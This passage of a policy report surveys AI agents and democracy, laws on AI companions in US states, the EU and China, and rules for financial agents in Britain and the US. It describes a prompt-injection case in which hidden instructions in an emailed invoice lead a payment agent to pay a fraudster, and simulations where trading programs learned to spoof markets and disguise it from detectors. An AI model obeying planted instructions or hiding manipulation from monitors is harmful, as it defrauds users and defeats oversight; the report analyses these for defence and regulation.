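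Kapoor and colleagues take several objections to advocates seriously. People may prefer the convenience of a platform agent, as they have with most online services. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, and a company that sells advocates may later find it more profitable to betray its users. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed, and criminals could use advocates too. Kapoor and colleagues reply that there is a spectrum between platform agents and advocates, and that any safe move towards advocates would help. They also think advocates are more likely to succeed than earlier attempts because an agent can do the tedious work of moving between services.

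The reply argues persuasively for making it easy to switch agents, but is less persuasive in calling advocates, with proper safeguards, a "pareto improvement", a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Platform companies would plainly lose, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that a decentralised system would be riskier. The clearing houses could also become powerful. Kapoor and colleagues doubt this because each would perform only one function, but card networks became very powerful by specialising in payments.

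### Agents as prosthetics, shields and advocates

Lazar and Cuéllar propose three roles in which agents could strengthen democracy. One, a *cognitive prosthetic*, helps people act on their considered goals. If Ana cares about housing but always misses the council's consultations, an agent could warn her of the deadline and explain the plans. It could also help her work out what she wants from the council, but this is more delicate because an agent that helps Ana decide what she wants is well placed to manipulate her.

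A *shield* protects its user from other agents. It might hide her activity from advertisers, or privately monitor her conversations with a companion and warn her of manipulation. A general warning before a chat with AI helps people resist persuasion, which gives this idea some indirect support. But false alarms could be a serious problem. The steered assistant in the basic income experiment raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations. Suppose a shield correctly classifies 95% of conversations, whether steered or not. Out of 1,000, it would catch about 32 of the 34 steered ones and wrongly flag about 48 of the other 966. Three in five warnings would be false, and Ana might soon ignore them all. The shield would also have to read her most private conversations, making it an attractive target for anyone who wanted to manipulate her.

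An *advocate*, in Lazar and Cuéllar's sense, asserts its user's rights. It could help a tenant answer lawsuits that her landlord files only to exhaust her, or help a small charity put its members' case to the government. But the landlord can also buy agents, and probably better ones. If every group sent the government thousands of well-written submissions, officials might stop reading them. An agent that speaks for excluded people could also become an excuse for not letting them take part themselves. Some democratic functions should arguably stay with people in any case.

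Nobody seems to have tested these proposals on a large scale, so most of their rows in the map would contain arguments rather than test results. Small trials would be fairly easy to run. A city could offer randomly chosen residents an agent that alerts them to consultations, then record how many took part and whether they came from groups that rarely do.

### The bias towards new technology

People who study a new technology tend to exaggerate how much it will matter because they focus on what it can do and pay less attention to everything else that shapes politics. Lazar and Cuéllar add that researchers accept predictions of harm more readily than predictions of benefit, since nobody expects people who predict harm to prove it by building the dangerous product.

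Synthetic media show that predicted harms to democracy may not occur. Experts expected 2024 to be the "first AI election", as The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls, and feared a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. By 2025, Lazar and Cuéllar judged synthetic content to have been more or less irrelevant to democracy's troubles, which had many other causes.

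Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million in the 2026 election cycle, compared with $50,000 in 2024. This increase does not show that the advertisements changed any votes. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts also worry voters will start doubting what is real as well as falling for fakes. The prediction of widespread doubt may turn out to be more accurate than the prediction of mass deception, but it is also harder to disprove.

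A risk map can reduce this bias if every row also records what would probably have happened without agents. The far right gained votes after banking crises long before language models existed. If it gained a third more votes after a crisis that agents had helped cause, agents would share the blame for the crisis, but voters would be reacting as they had to earlier crises.

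## Laws on AI companions

American states have passed laws on AI companions quickly, mostly because of suicides and other harm to children. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 2026 across 37 states. The laws that have passed do much less to address the danger that worries Lazar and Cuéllar, which is that a companion could secretly steer adults' political views.

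### The first twelve states

By September 2026, twelve states had laws on AI companions. The lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared them in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington will take effect in 2027.

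All twelve laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, but the details vary. Washington forbids chatbots from claiming to be human to anyone, while several other states forbid this only with minors. New York's first companion law, from 2025, requires a reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a person, as WSHU (2025) reported. Oregon expects providers to draw on clinical expertise when deciding how to respond to someone who keeps talking about suicide after receiving a hotline number.

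Ten of the twelve laws give minors extra protection. Providers must usually take "reasonable measures" to block sexual content, avoid rewarding longer use and stop the chatbot discouraging a child from seeking an adult's help. Connecticut goes further and bans a provider from offering a companion to minors if the provider could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

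California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines AI companions in the most common way, as AI that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. Users injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, providers must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This will give researchers a regular statistic on companions, though not one that measures manipulation.

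### New York and California regulate the companion's behaviour

In autumn 2026, New York and California went further and regulated how a companion treats a child. California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide and whose parents have sued OpenAI. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a child's companion must by default not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and must limit the child to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, although the memory rules are looser from the age of 16. Providers must take reasonable measures against fourteen behaviours, such as simulating romantic interest and encouraging the child to rely on the companion for emotional support.

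New York's law, signed on 28 October, instead bans twelve "unsafe" features. According to the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a companion may not suggest to a minor that it has human emotions or a personal relationship with the child. It may not flatter, present anything as its own opinion, or ask about the child's feelings unprompted. It also may not use personal information that the child disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

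| | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main start date | January 2026 | July 2027 | January 2027 |
| Products covered | AI that can meet social needs and keep up a relationship | The same | Nearly all conversational generative AI |
| Disclosure | Required if a reasonable person could mistake the AI for a human | Repeated notices to children | Bans suggesting to minors that the AI is human or alive |
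| Crisis protocol | Required for all users | More detailed for children; may include telling a parent | None, but bans content that promotes self-harm |
| Emotional manipulation | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect children | Outright bans for minors |
| Audits | None | Independent audit by 2029, then every two years | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation |

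In California, a provider can defend itself by showing that it assessed the risks and took sensible precautions, even if a child was harmed. Until 2032, the audit requirement exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which probably include most of those that specialise in companions. The full audit reports are confidential, and the public gets only a summary.

New York's rules are harder to satisfy with paperwork, but it is unclear what they prohibit. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) cites the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that". This could be encouragement or illegal flattery. It is also unclear whether a single sentence would count as a violation. If it did, a hundred prohibited compliments could cost a provider $2.5 million.

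The limit on memory could put a child in danger. In another of the Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a chocolate bar the next. The chatbot may not be allowed to use the first conversation to warn the child. California's law avoids this problem because its memory restriction has an exception for information needed to keep a child safe.

California may have accidentally created a different gap. SB 1119 deletes the older law's special duties towards known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion has no start date of its own, so it presumably takes effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws of 2026. The new protections start six months later.

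### The fight over general assistants

Whether these laws cover ChatGPT depends on how they define a companion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* distinguishes definitions based on what a system can do, how it behaves, and what its makers intend. Definitions based on intent are the easiest to avoid, because a company can market its chatbot as a work tool. A definition based on conversation alone is too broad. IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate* warns that Washington's law could cover a shop's chatbot if the shop uses it to build brand loyalty.

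The broadest approach covers public chatbots that primarily simulate human conversation, whether or not they are designed for companionship. Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* attributes this approach to Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. New York's new law is similarly broad. It exempts customer service bots and technical assistants only if they can't discuss anything else, so it covers a coding assistant that will also discuss a teenager's personal problems.

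Business groups object to this breadth. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft would cover homework tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants that don't pose the dangers of companions. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, made a similar complaint about the final law.

Technology companies have also tried to write the definitions themselves. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that they were seeking safety rules that would exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that five of six similar state bills exempted web applications, which could have let companies such as Meta or Google avoid the rules. Some of the bills also allowed only the attorney general to enforce them, so an injured user could not sue.

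Campaigners help to write bills too. New York State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed her bill with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*. Outside help with drafting is not improper in itself, and companies often understand their products better than legislators do. But an exemption for web applications is hard to justify, because a lonely person can become attached to a chatbot in a browser as easily as to one in an app. Ordinary assistants are also fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment in the British trial. A stronger objection is that New York puts a homework tool under the same strict rules as a virtual girlfriend. Lawmakers could fix this by setting lighter duties for products that don't keep up a relationship, instead of exempting whole products.

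### Lawsuits under consumer law

States can sue a provider under general consumer protection laws, even without a law on AI companions. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed such a suit against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

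The allegation most relevant to social manipulation is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If the courts accept that this can deceive consumers, the principle would protect adults as well as children. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has built-in protections for young users and that teenagers use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average. However, that average could include a small group who use it for hours a day and are most at risk.

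Florida is also suing OpenAI. According to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state wants the court to declare the distribution of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance and to stop OpenAI from presenting the product as safe. New York and California are leading a wider investigation. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York has subpoenaed OpenAI for information about its advertising, how it keeps users engaged, and how it treats older people as well as minors. The documents OpenAI provides in response could show outsiders for the first time how a large provider tries to hold people's attention.

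### The federal government

Congress has passed no law on AI companions. The GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors. ABA Journal's *State Regulation* reported that the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. A year after the bill was introduced, Congress was still doing little to regulate AI, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

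In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). A president can't repeal state laws by himself, but the order set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge them in court. It also called for a federal law to replace state AI rules, with an exception for child safety. That exception would leave most companion laws in place, but it wouldn't protect a state law against the political manipulation of adults.

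State officials from both parties have resisted. A month before the order, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Seven of the eight states that later sued OpenAI voted for Trump by at least ten points in 2024.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has sent mixed signals. In September 2025, its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) required several companion companies to hand over information on their safety, advertising and data handling for a study with no direct enforcement purpose. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* found that the agency seemed to have largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do. Then in October 2026 the FTC sent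 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

### Europe and China

The EU has no separate law on AI companions, but parts of the AI Act apply to them. People must be told that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans manipulation, and this ban covers adults and is broader than anything in the American statutes. It prohibits AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Another ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or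 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

European regulators can also use data protection law. Italy fined the maker of Replika, a popular companion app, €5 million, partly for poor age checks (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

China has taken emotional dependence among adults more seriously than American lawmakers have. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would require providers to watch for signs of dependence and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation. The draft would also ban manipulating users into unreasonable decisions through "emotional traps" and require a security assessment for services with a million registered users. The final rules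 may differ.

The Chinese draft also banned content that endangers national security, a phrase the government can interpret to include criticism of itself. Such rules might protect Ana from a scammer or a foreign power, but not from a government that wanted her companion to make her more loyal to it.

### Where the laws stop

Suppose a political movement buys Ana's AI companion and secretly instructs it to convince her that voting is pointless. California's SB 243 would not stop this. It requires a suicide-prevention protocol and, in some cases, a notice that the companion is AI, which Ana already knows.

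SB 1119 is slightly more useful. The secret instruction might count as a "substantial modification", an update that materially changes what the companion does. The new owner would then have to assess the companion's risks again. But the assessment covers only harm to children, and political manipulation is not among the harms listed. The law also bans selling the personal information a child reveals to a companion. It doesn't define selling, and California's general privacy law does not treat handing over data in a merger as a sale, so the ban might not apply when someone buys the whole company.

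New York's law applies the restrictions to every user until the provider has established that the user is an adult. Ana's companion therefore may not tell her that in its opinion voting is pointless until she has passed an age check. Even before the check, it could keep mentioning news stories about broken election promises, as long as it didn't present anything as its own view.

An older California law, from 2018, bans using a bot to influence someone's vote if the bot's user intends to mislead that person about whether it is a bot and to deceive them about the content of the message. The law could apply to an AI that poses as Ana's new human friend, but it would not apply to a companion that admits to being software.

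The closest American answer to covert steering is a policy the FTC proposed in July 2026. Under this policy, developers would probably be guilty of false advertising if they steered a model's answers towards goals its users did not expect, unless they clearly disclosed those goals. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), which criticizes the proposal, points out that it does not identify a single deceived consumer. If the FTC adopted the policy, the agency could still use it against the new owner of Ana's companion. But the policy would only explain how the FTC interprets existing law, and the courts could disagree.

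European law goes further. Besides its ban on manipulation, the AI Act classifies AI intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. From December 2027, anyone who gave a companion this purpose would have to register it and meet the other high-risk duties. Someone secretly manipulating voters would be unlikely to register, but a regulator that found the companion's instruction to influence votes could punish the failure to register without proving that anyone's vote had changed. If a party had paid for this influence, the EU's rules on political advertising might also require a label naming the sponsor.

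The ban on manipulation itself would be harder to use. A changed vote may not count as "significant harm", since the Act's preamble mainly mentions damage to people's health or finances. Proving an effect would also be difficult, because the best experiment on covert steering found almost none. None of the European rules requires a company to tell users when their companion has a new owner.

Companion laws also barely cover what a companion does in the user's accounts. Californian providers will have to assess foreseeable financial harm to children, which might include harm from a companion that can spend a child's money. The three American statutes in the table do not restrict a companion from donating to a campaign, signing a petition or writing to a member of Congress in an adult user's name. General laws against fraud and unauthorised payments would apply if Ana had not agreed, but if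 she had given her companion broad permission months earlier, it would be much less clear that anyone had broken the law.

Some laws cover political manipulation by AI companions, but almost none of the American companion statutes do, because their drafters had children in mind.

### Making providers prove that companions are safe

Lazar and Cuéllar want to put the burden of proof on providers. A company would have to show that its companion neither manipulates nor harms people, rather than a victim or regulator having to show that it does. This makes sense because the provider has the conversations, the companion's instructions and the results of its own tests. Ana has only her own chats, so she could not know whether the companion had told thousands of other people the same thing.

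California's audits are a step in this direction, although only for children. Connecticut's rule is another, because a provider has to consider what its companion can do before offering it to a minor.

The most serious practical objection is that auditors can't prove that a companion never steers its users. Suppose they hold 3,000 test conversations and find no steering. If *p* is the true share of conversations with steering, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5% when *p* is 0.001, so the auditors can be fairly confident that steering occurs in less than 0.1% of conversations. A companion that holds five million conversations a day could still steer users in nearly 5,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the owner doesn't target only certain users, such as undecided voters in one region.

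Regulators face the same problem with medicines. They set tests in advance and decide how much risk is acceptable, rather than demand proof that a drug will never hurt anyone. A law on AI companions could do the same, for instance by requiring a trial that compares the views and wellbeing of a companion's users with those of people who use a plain chatbot. The British trial shows that researchers can run such experiments with thousands of people. But unlike an approved medicine, a companion can change in an afternoon if the company rewrites its instructions, so auditors would also need the current instructions and a record of every change.

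Free speech protections are a bigger obstacle in the United States. The Supreme Court has protected video games as speech, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* it treated a platform's choices about what to show as editorial judgement. Techdirt argues that steering a chatbot is the same kind of editing. Its example is Truthly, an openly Catholic chatbot that might face false advertising charges for giving Catholic answers. A rule requiring companies to prove before release that their companions are not manipulative would be even more vulnerable to challenge, because American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to speak.

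The courts have not settled whether a companion's words deserve this protection. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech. The parties later settled. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill for state legislators from the campaign group EPIC, would treat chatbots as products. The comparison with newspapers also seems weak when a companion has been secretly taken over. Readers know that a newspaper has editors, but Ana would have no reason to suspect that her companion had begun working for a political movement. A duty to disclose who is paying for political messages would probably survive a legal challenge more easily than a ban on the messages.

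If a government agency decides which answers count as manipulative, an administration could use that power against chatbots that criticise it. The FTC's proposal carries this risk because the agency would have to judge whether a developer had sacrificed accuracy for some other goal. On political questions, that judgement is often political. Rules about hidden instructions and payments involve much less of this kind of judgement.

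Age checks raise a privacy problem because a law that protects only children makes adults prove their age. New York doesn't accept a user's own claim to be an adult. Providers there must offer more than one kind of check, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the provider, and must delete the data afterwards. California relies on age information from the phone's operating system or app store, so fewer companies need to collect it. A provider there can also avoid checking by giving everyone the children's protections. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank ITIF, opposes age verification and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Of these, only transparency would help an adult whose companion had a new owner.

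Adults may also want the features that these laws treat as unsafe. A widower might like a companion that remembers his wife's name and asks how he slept. ITIF's *AI companions risk over regulation with state legislation* (2025) notes that adults can benefit from companions too. This is a good argument against extending New York's bans to everyone, but a poor one against the burden of proof, at least for covert steering, because the widower did not choose a companion that secretly serves someone else's interests.

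## Rules for financial agents

Laws on AI companions do little for adults, but laws on payments, investments and consumer contracts already protect them. Their drafters mostly assumed that a person would decide to move money. In 2026 British regulators began working out in detail how their rules apply when an AI agent makes that decision.

### Britain's plans

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how British financial firms treat their customers. Its board asked Sheldon Mills, a departing official, how AI could change household finance by 2030. In July, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) concluded that the FCA's rules work well as long as people make the decisions. Mills expects the rules to come under strain as customers let AI agents act within set limits and monitor the results instead of approving each action.

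In October the FCA's data chief, Jessica Rusu (2026), in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, announced a framework for agents that act in financial services. It will cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Mills explains why each of these needs work:

- *Identity*: Britain has no register of companies that operate agents, so a bank can't reliably tell a customer's agent from an impostor.
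- *Delegated authority*: When people in Britain share bank data with another company, they click "approve". That doesn't suit an agent that may act weeks later and at several firms.
- *Accountability*: Several companies may contribute to one decision, which makes it hard to show who caused a loss.
- *Execution*: The payment rules assume that a person approves each payment.

Mills recommends developing the standards as part of open finance, a British project to let people share their financial data between firms. He admits that agents may spread faster than open finance does.

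Other regulators are involved too, because an agent that shops also handles personal data and makes consumer contracts. The FCA works with the competition, data protection and communications regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November, the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of companies (DRCF, 2026). According to *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), the regulators complained in the letter that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain eight days later. The competition regulator, the CMA (2026), said the same day that Meta must describe the product clearly and offer fair terms, like any other business.

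### An agent that informs and an agent that moves money

Whether a product needs the FCA's authorisation depends on what it does, so a company can't avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. The FCA's web page *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) sets out what the regulator expects. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists the activities that may need authorisation: payment services, financial promotions, certain information services, credit broking and financial advice.

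In the UK, the rules for a financial agent depend on what it does. An agent that explains how share funds work probably needs no authorisation. If it tells a customer to buy a particular fund because of her age and income, it may be giving regulated advice. Transferring her money may be a payment service, and finding her a loan may be credit broking. An update could add a new activity, so the Financial Conduct Authority plans to keep assessing these products after their launch.

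An authorised firm has to follow the FCA's general rules. The Consumer Duty requires it to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives. The Senior Managers Regime makes individual managers answerable for what happens in their part of the business. The FCA said in December 2025 that it would apply both to agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). A firm stays responsible even if another company supplied the AI.

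These duties require more of a bank when its agent moves money. If the agent only informs Ana, the bank can test its answers and explain their limits, and Ana still decides. If the agent moves her savings, the bank needs controls that work in real time, including when markets are in turmoil. It also has to show that Ana understood what she agreed to, even though the agent may make thousands of small decisions afterwards. Mills doubts that one-time consent would be enough.

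Many agents that only inform fall outside the FCA's rules. About 26% of British adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and Mills found that few realise they may have no formal route to compensation. A bank can offer Ana recommendations meant for people like her, but needs permission to give personal advice. A chatbot can discuss her own finances in detail without that permission if it stops short of personal advice, but the boundary is unclear. Mills recommended a review of this boundary within three to six months, and the FCA will carry it out, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. Meanwhile, the FCA expects AI companies to provide clear disclaimers, backed by safeguards in the product.

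Banks also have to prepare for their customers' agents. The FCA wants them to work out how to recognise an agent, what its principal has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payments. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that on 30 November the FCA published examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits.

### When a fraudster tricks the agent

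*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the London security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical very small business whose agent pays routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent follows them without the owner clicking on anything or approving the payment.

British banks must refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. But a customer can consent in advance, and the owner told the agent to pay invoices, so the bank can argue that she authorised this one. She can reply that permission to pay a supplier doesn't cover a payee named in a hidden message. The rules don't resolve this dispute. A precise mandate would help her. If the bank had agreed that the agent could pay only ten named suppliers at verified accounts, a payment to anyone else would clearly be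 unauthorised.

Since October 2024, British banks have also had to refund most victims of *authorised push payment fraud*, in which a fraudster persuades someone to send a bank transfer. Very small businesses qualify. But the definition requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and this fraudster deceived software. The owner could therefore be refused a refund under the first rule because the payment counts as authorised, and under this one because no person was deceived.

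As a result, people may lose protection by delegating more to agents. In June 2026 a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT was recommending fake websites that copied Russell & Bromley, a shoe brand whose site had closed. If Ana had followed such a link and sent the fraudsters a bank transfer, they would have deceived her personally, and the refund rules could cover her. If her agent had found the site and paid without asking her, the bank could argue that it didn't owe her a refund.

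When an agent overspends, who is liable depends partly on who knew about the limit. If Ana's bank had agreed to a £300 limit and let through a £400 payment, she would have a strong case for a refund. If she had told only the agent's provider, the bank could say that it had received a valid instruction, and she would have to pursue the provider. If the agent stays within its limit but buys the wrong bicycle, Ana has authorised the payment, but British law lets her cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery.

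### American rules on the same losses

American law gives less protection to people who hand over their login or card. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its regulations, a consumer who quickly reports a stolen card or login usually loses no more than $50. But a transfer is generally not "unauthorised" if the consumer gave the login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. This rule wasn't written with software in mind, and a bank could argue either that Ana gave her login to the agent's provider or that the agent was merely her tool. She would struggle to recover the money in both cases. She would have a stronger claim if a thief used hidden text to steal her login and then made the transfer himself, because that transfer would be unauthorised.

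A similar rule covers credit cards, and courts have applied it to human agents who overspend. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500, but the associate spent more than $5,000. An Alabama court held that the $50 limit on the cardholder's liability did not apply, because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card. A court that treated an AI agent the same way would make Ana pay for its overspending.

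She would probably be bound by the purchase too. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that 49 states have adopted, allows "electronic agents" to make contracts even if no person reviews what they do. The Act lets a person undo some of her own mistakes, such as typing 11 instead of 1 on a website that gives her no chance to correct it. It does not clearly extend this protection to mistakes by her own agent.

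| What happens | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its spending limit | Refund likely if the bank had agreed to the limit; otherwise unclear | Refund doubtful if the customer gave the agent her card or login |
| The agent buys the wrong item within its limit | Customer can cancel most online purchases within 14 days | Return depends mainly on the shop's policy |
| Hidden text tricks the agent into paying a fraudster | Unclear under both refund rules | Refund doubtful, since the customer's own agent made the payment |
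| A thief steals the login and makes the payment himself | Refund likely unless the customer was grossly negligent | Refund likely, minus $50 if she reports it quickly |

Banks and card companies can promise more than the law requires, as American Express has done for registered agents. The table also leaves out stablecoin payments, where there may be no bank to ask for a refund.

### Who should share the loss

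Freshfields (2026), a law firm, suggests that British regulators might extend their existing approach to authorised push payment fraud to cover payments made by AI agents. Under that approach, the customer's bank refunds her up to £85,000 and recovers half of the refund from the bank that received the money. If an agent sent a fraudster £100,000, each bank would pay £42,500 and the customer would lose £15,000.

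The company that built the agent would pay nothing under this arrangement, although it is in the best position to make the agent ignore hidden instructions. Banks would have a strong reason to keep other companies' agents out. RUSI notes that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has already warned customers about "rogue agents". Mills expects a similar result if liability stays unclear, because a bank that might have to pay for an agent's mistakes will ask the customer to confirm every step. It would make more sense for the bank to refund the customer promptly and then recover the money from the agent's provider if the agent was at fault. Banks would need evidence of what went wrong, which is another reason to require activity records.

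### Regulators who rely on existing rules and those who want new ones

The FCA considers its general rules sufficient. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi (2026), argued in June that AI evolves faster than traditional regulation and that the FCA should pay more attention to competition and system-wide risk. According to Wiles, in *FCA speaks on regulation in the age of AI*, he did not abandon the view that existing frameworks can manage the risks. Financial firms seem to agree. Mills received 140 written submissions, and respondents asked for clearer interpretation of the rules, not different ones. One advantage of a general duty is that it covers a new product from its first day.

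The case for new rules is strongest for payments. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects regulators to rewrite the British requirements on authentication, under which customers typically confirm a payment with two proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint. An agent cannot provide a fingerprint, so it must either keep asking its principal to confirm payments or rely on an exemption. Pinsent Masons also wants clear rules on liability. Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* reports that the FCA and the Treasury are considering whether agents require changes to the payment rules. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because hardly anyone in Britain wants to replace the general duties and even the FCA accepts that some specific rules may not work.

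Other countries have also mostly adapted what they had:

- **European Union**: Mills writes that the EU is addressing agents' authority through the AI Act and a planned payments law, PSD3. The payments law seems the better place for it, since the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't cover ordinary payments.
- **United States**: Financial regulators generally rely on existing rules, while state AI laws vary. The Securities and Exchange Commission had proposed making brokers and advisers remove conflicts of interest from technology that predicts or steers investors' behaviour, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Banking regulators had set up internal groups on AI by then.
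- **Singapore**: The Monetary Authority of Singapore has worked with companies on guidance and practical toolkits, based on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Mills classes the approach as voluntary and notes that it depends on trust between the authorities and industry.

Regulators may not have long to decide. Mills cites a figure of 120 million transactions initiated by agents on Alipay, the Chinese payment service, in one week of February 2026. Even if users confirmed many of those purchases, the figure shows how quickly agents can spread on a platform that people already use to pay. The tiny volumes that Western companies report are therefore a poor guide to the rest of the world.

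### Supervising a whole market

Refund rules don't help when many agents sell at once. Mills argues that supervisors who examine one firm at a time could miss a problem that is small at each firm but serious across the market, such as a faulty update to a model that all the firms use. He recommends that the FCA use AI to look for such patterns, while people still decide whether to intervene. The FCA has taken up this recommendation and plans to become an "agentic regulator", according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

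A more ambitious design comes from Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*. They argue that banks' usual method, which is to validate a model before use and review it periodically, doesn't suit systems that keep adapting. They propose four layers of continuous oversight:

1. Software beside each model checks its actions within milliseconds, can stop it, and records every intervention.
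2. The firm combines reports from all its models, so it can see whether several are failing together.
3. Regulators' own agents analyse anonymised data from many firms.
4. Independent auditors check the firms' systems.

Kurshan and colleagues illustrate the design with *spoofing*, in which a trader moves the price by placing orders it intends to cancel. Suppose an agent wants to sell 1,000 shares at £10. It places orders to buy 50,000, other traders conclude that demand is strong, and the price rises to £10.05. The agent sells its shares, earns an extra £50 and cancels its fake orders. It could repeat this hundreds of times a day.

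Trading programs can discover spoofing by themselves. In one simulated market, a program whose only goal was profit learned to spoof because it could place and cancel orders. In another, a program learned to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as ordinary trading. Neither program was a language model agent of the kind companies now sell.

Researchers also tested two remedies in these simulations. When they trained a second program to detect spoofing, the first eventually had to trade honestly to avoid detection. When they discouraged the profit-seeking program from actions that resembled known spoofing strategies, it spoofed much less often. A program might still find a strategy the researchers had not thought of.

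Kurshan and colleagues would place such detectors beside each model. A firm-level detector would look for agents that split the work, with one placing the fake orders and another making the sale. The regulator's detector would look for the same pattern across firms and alert a human investigator. Nobody has tested this combination. The abstract of *The Agentic Regulator* describes the controls as quarantining harmful behaviour "in real time", but the evidence covers only individual detectors and training methods in simulations.

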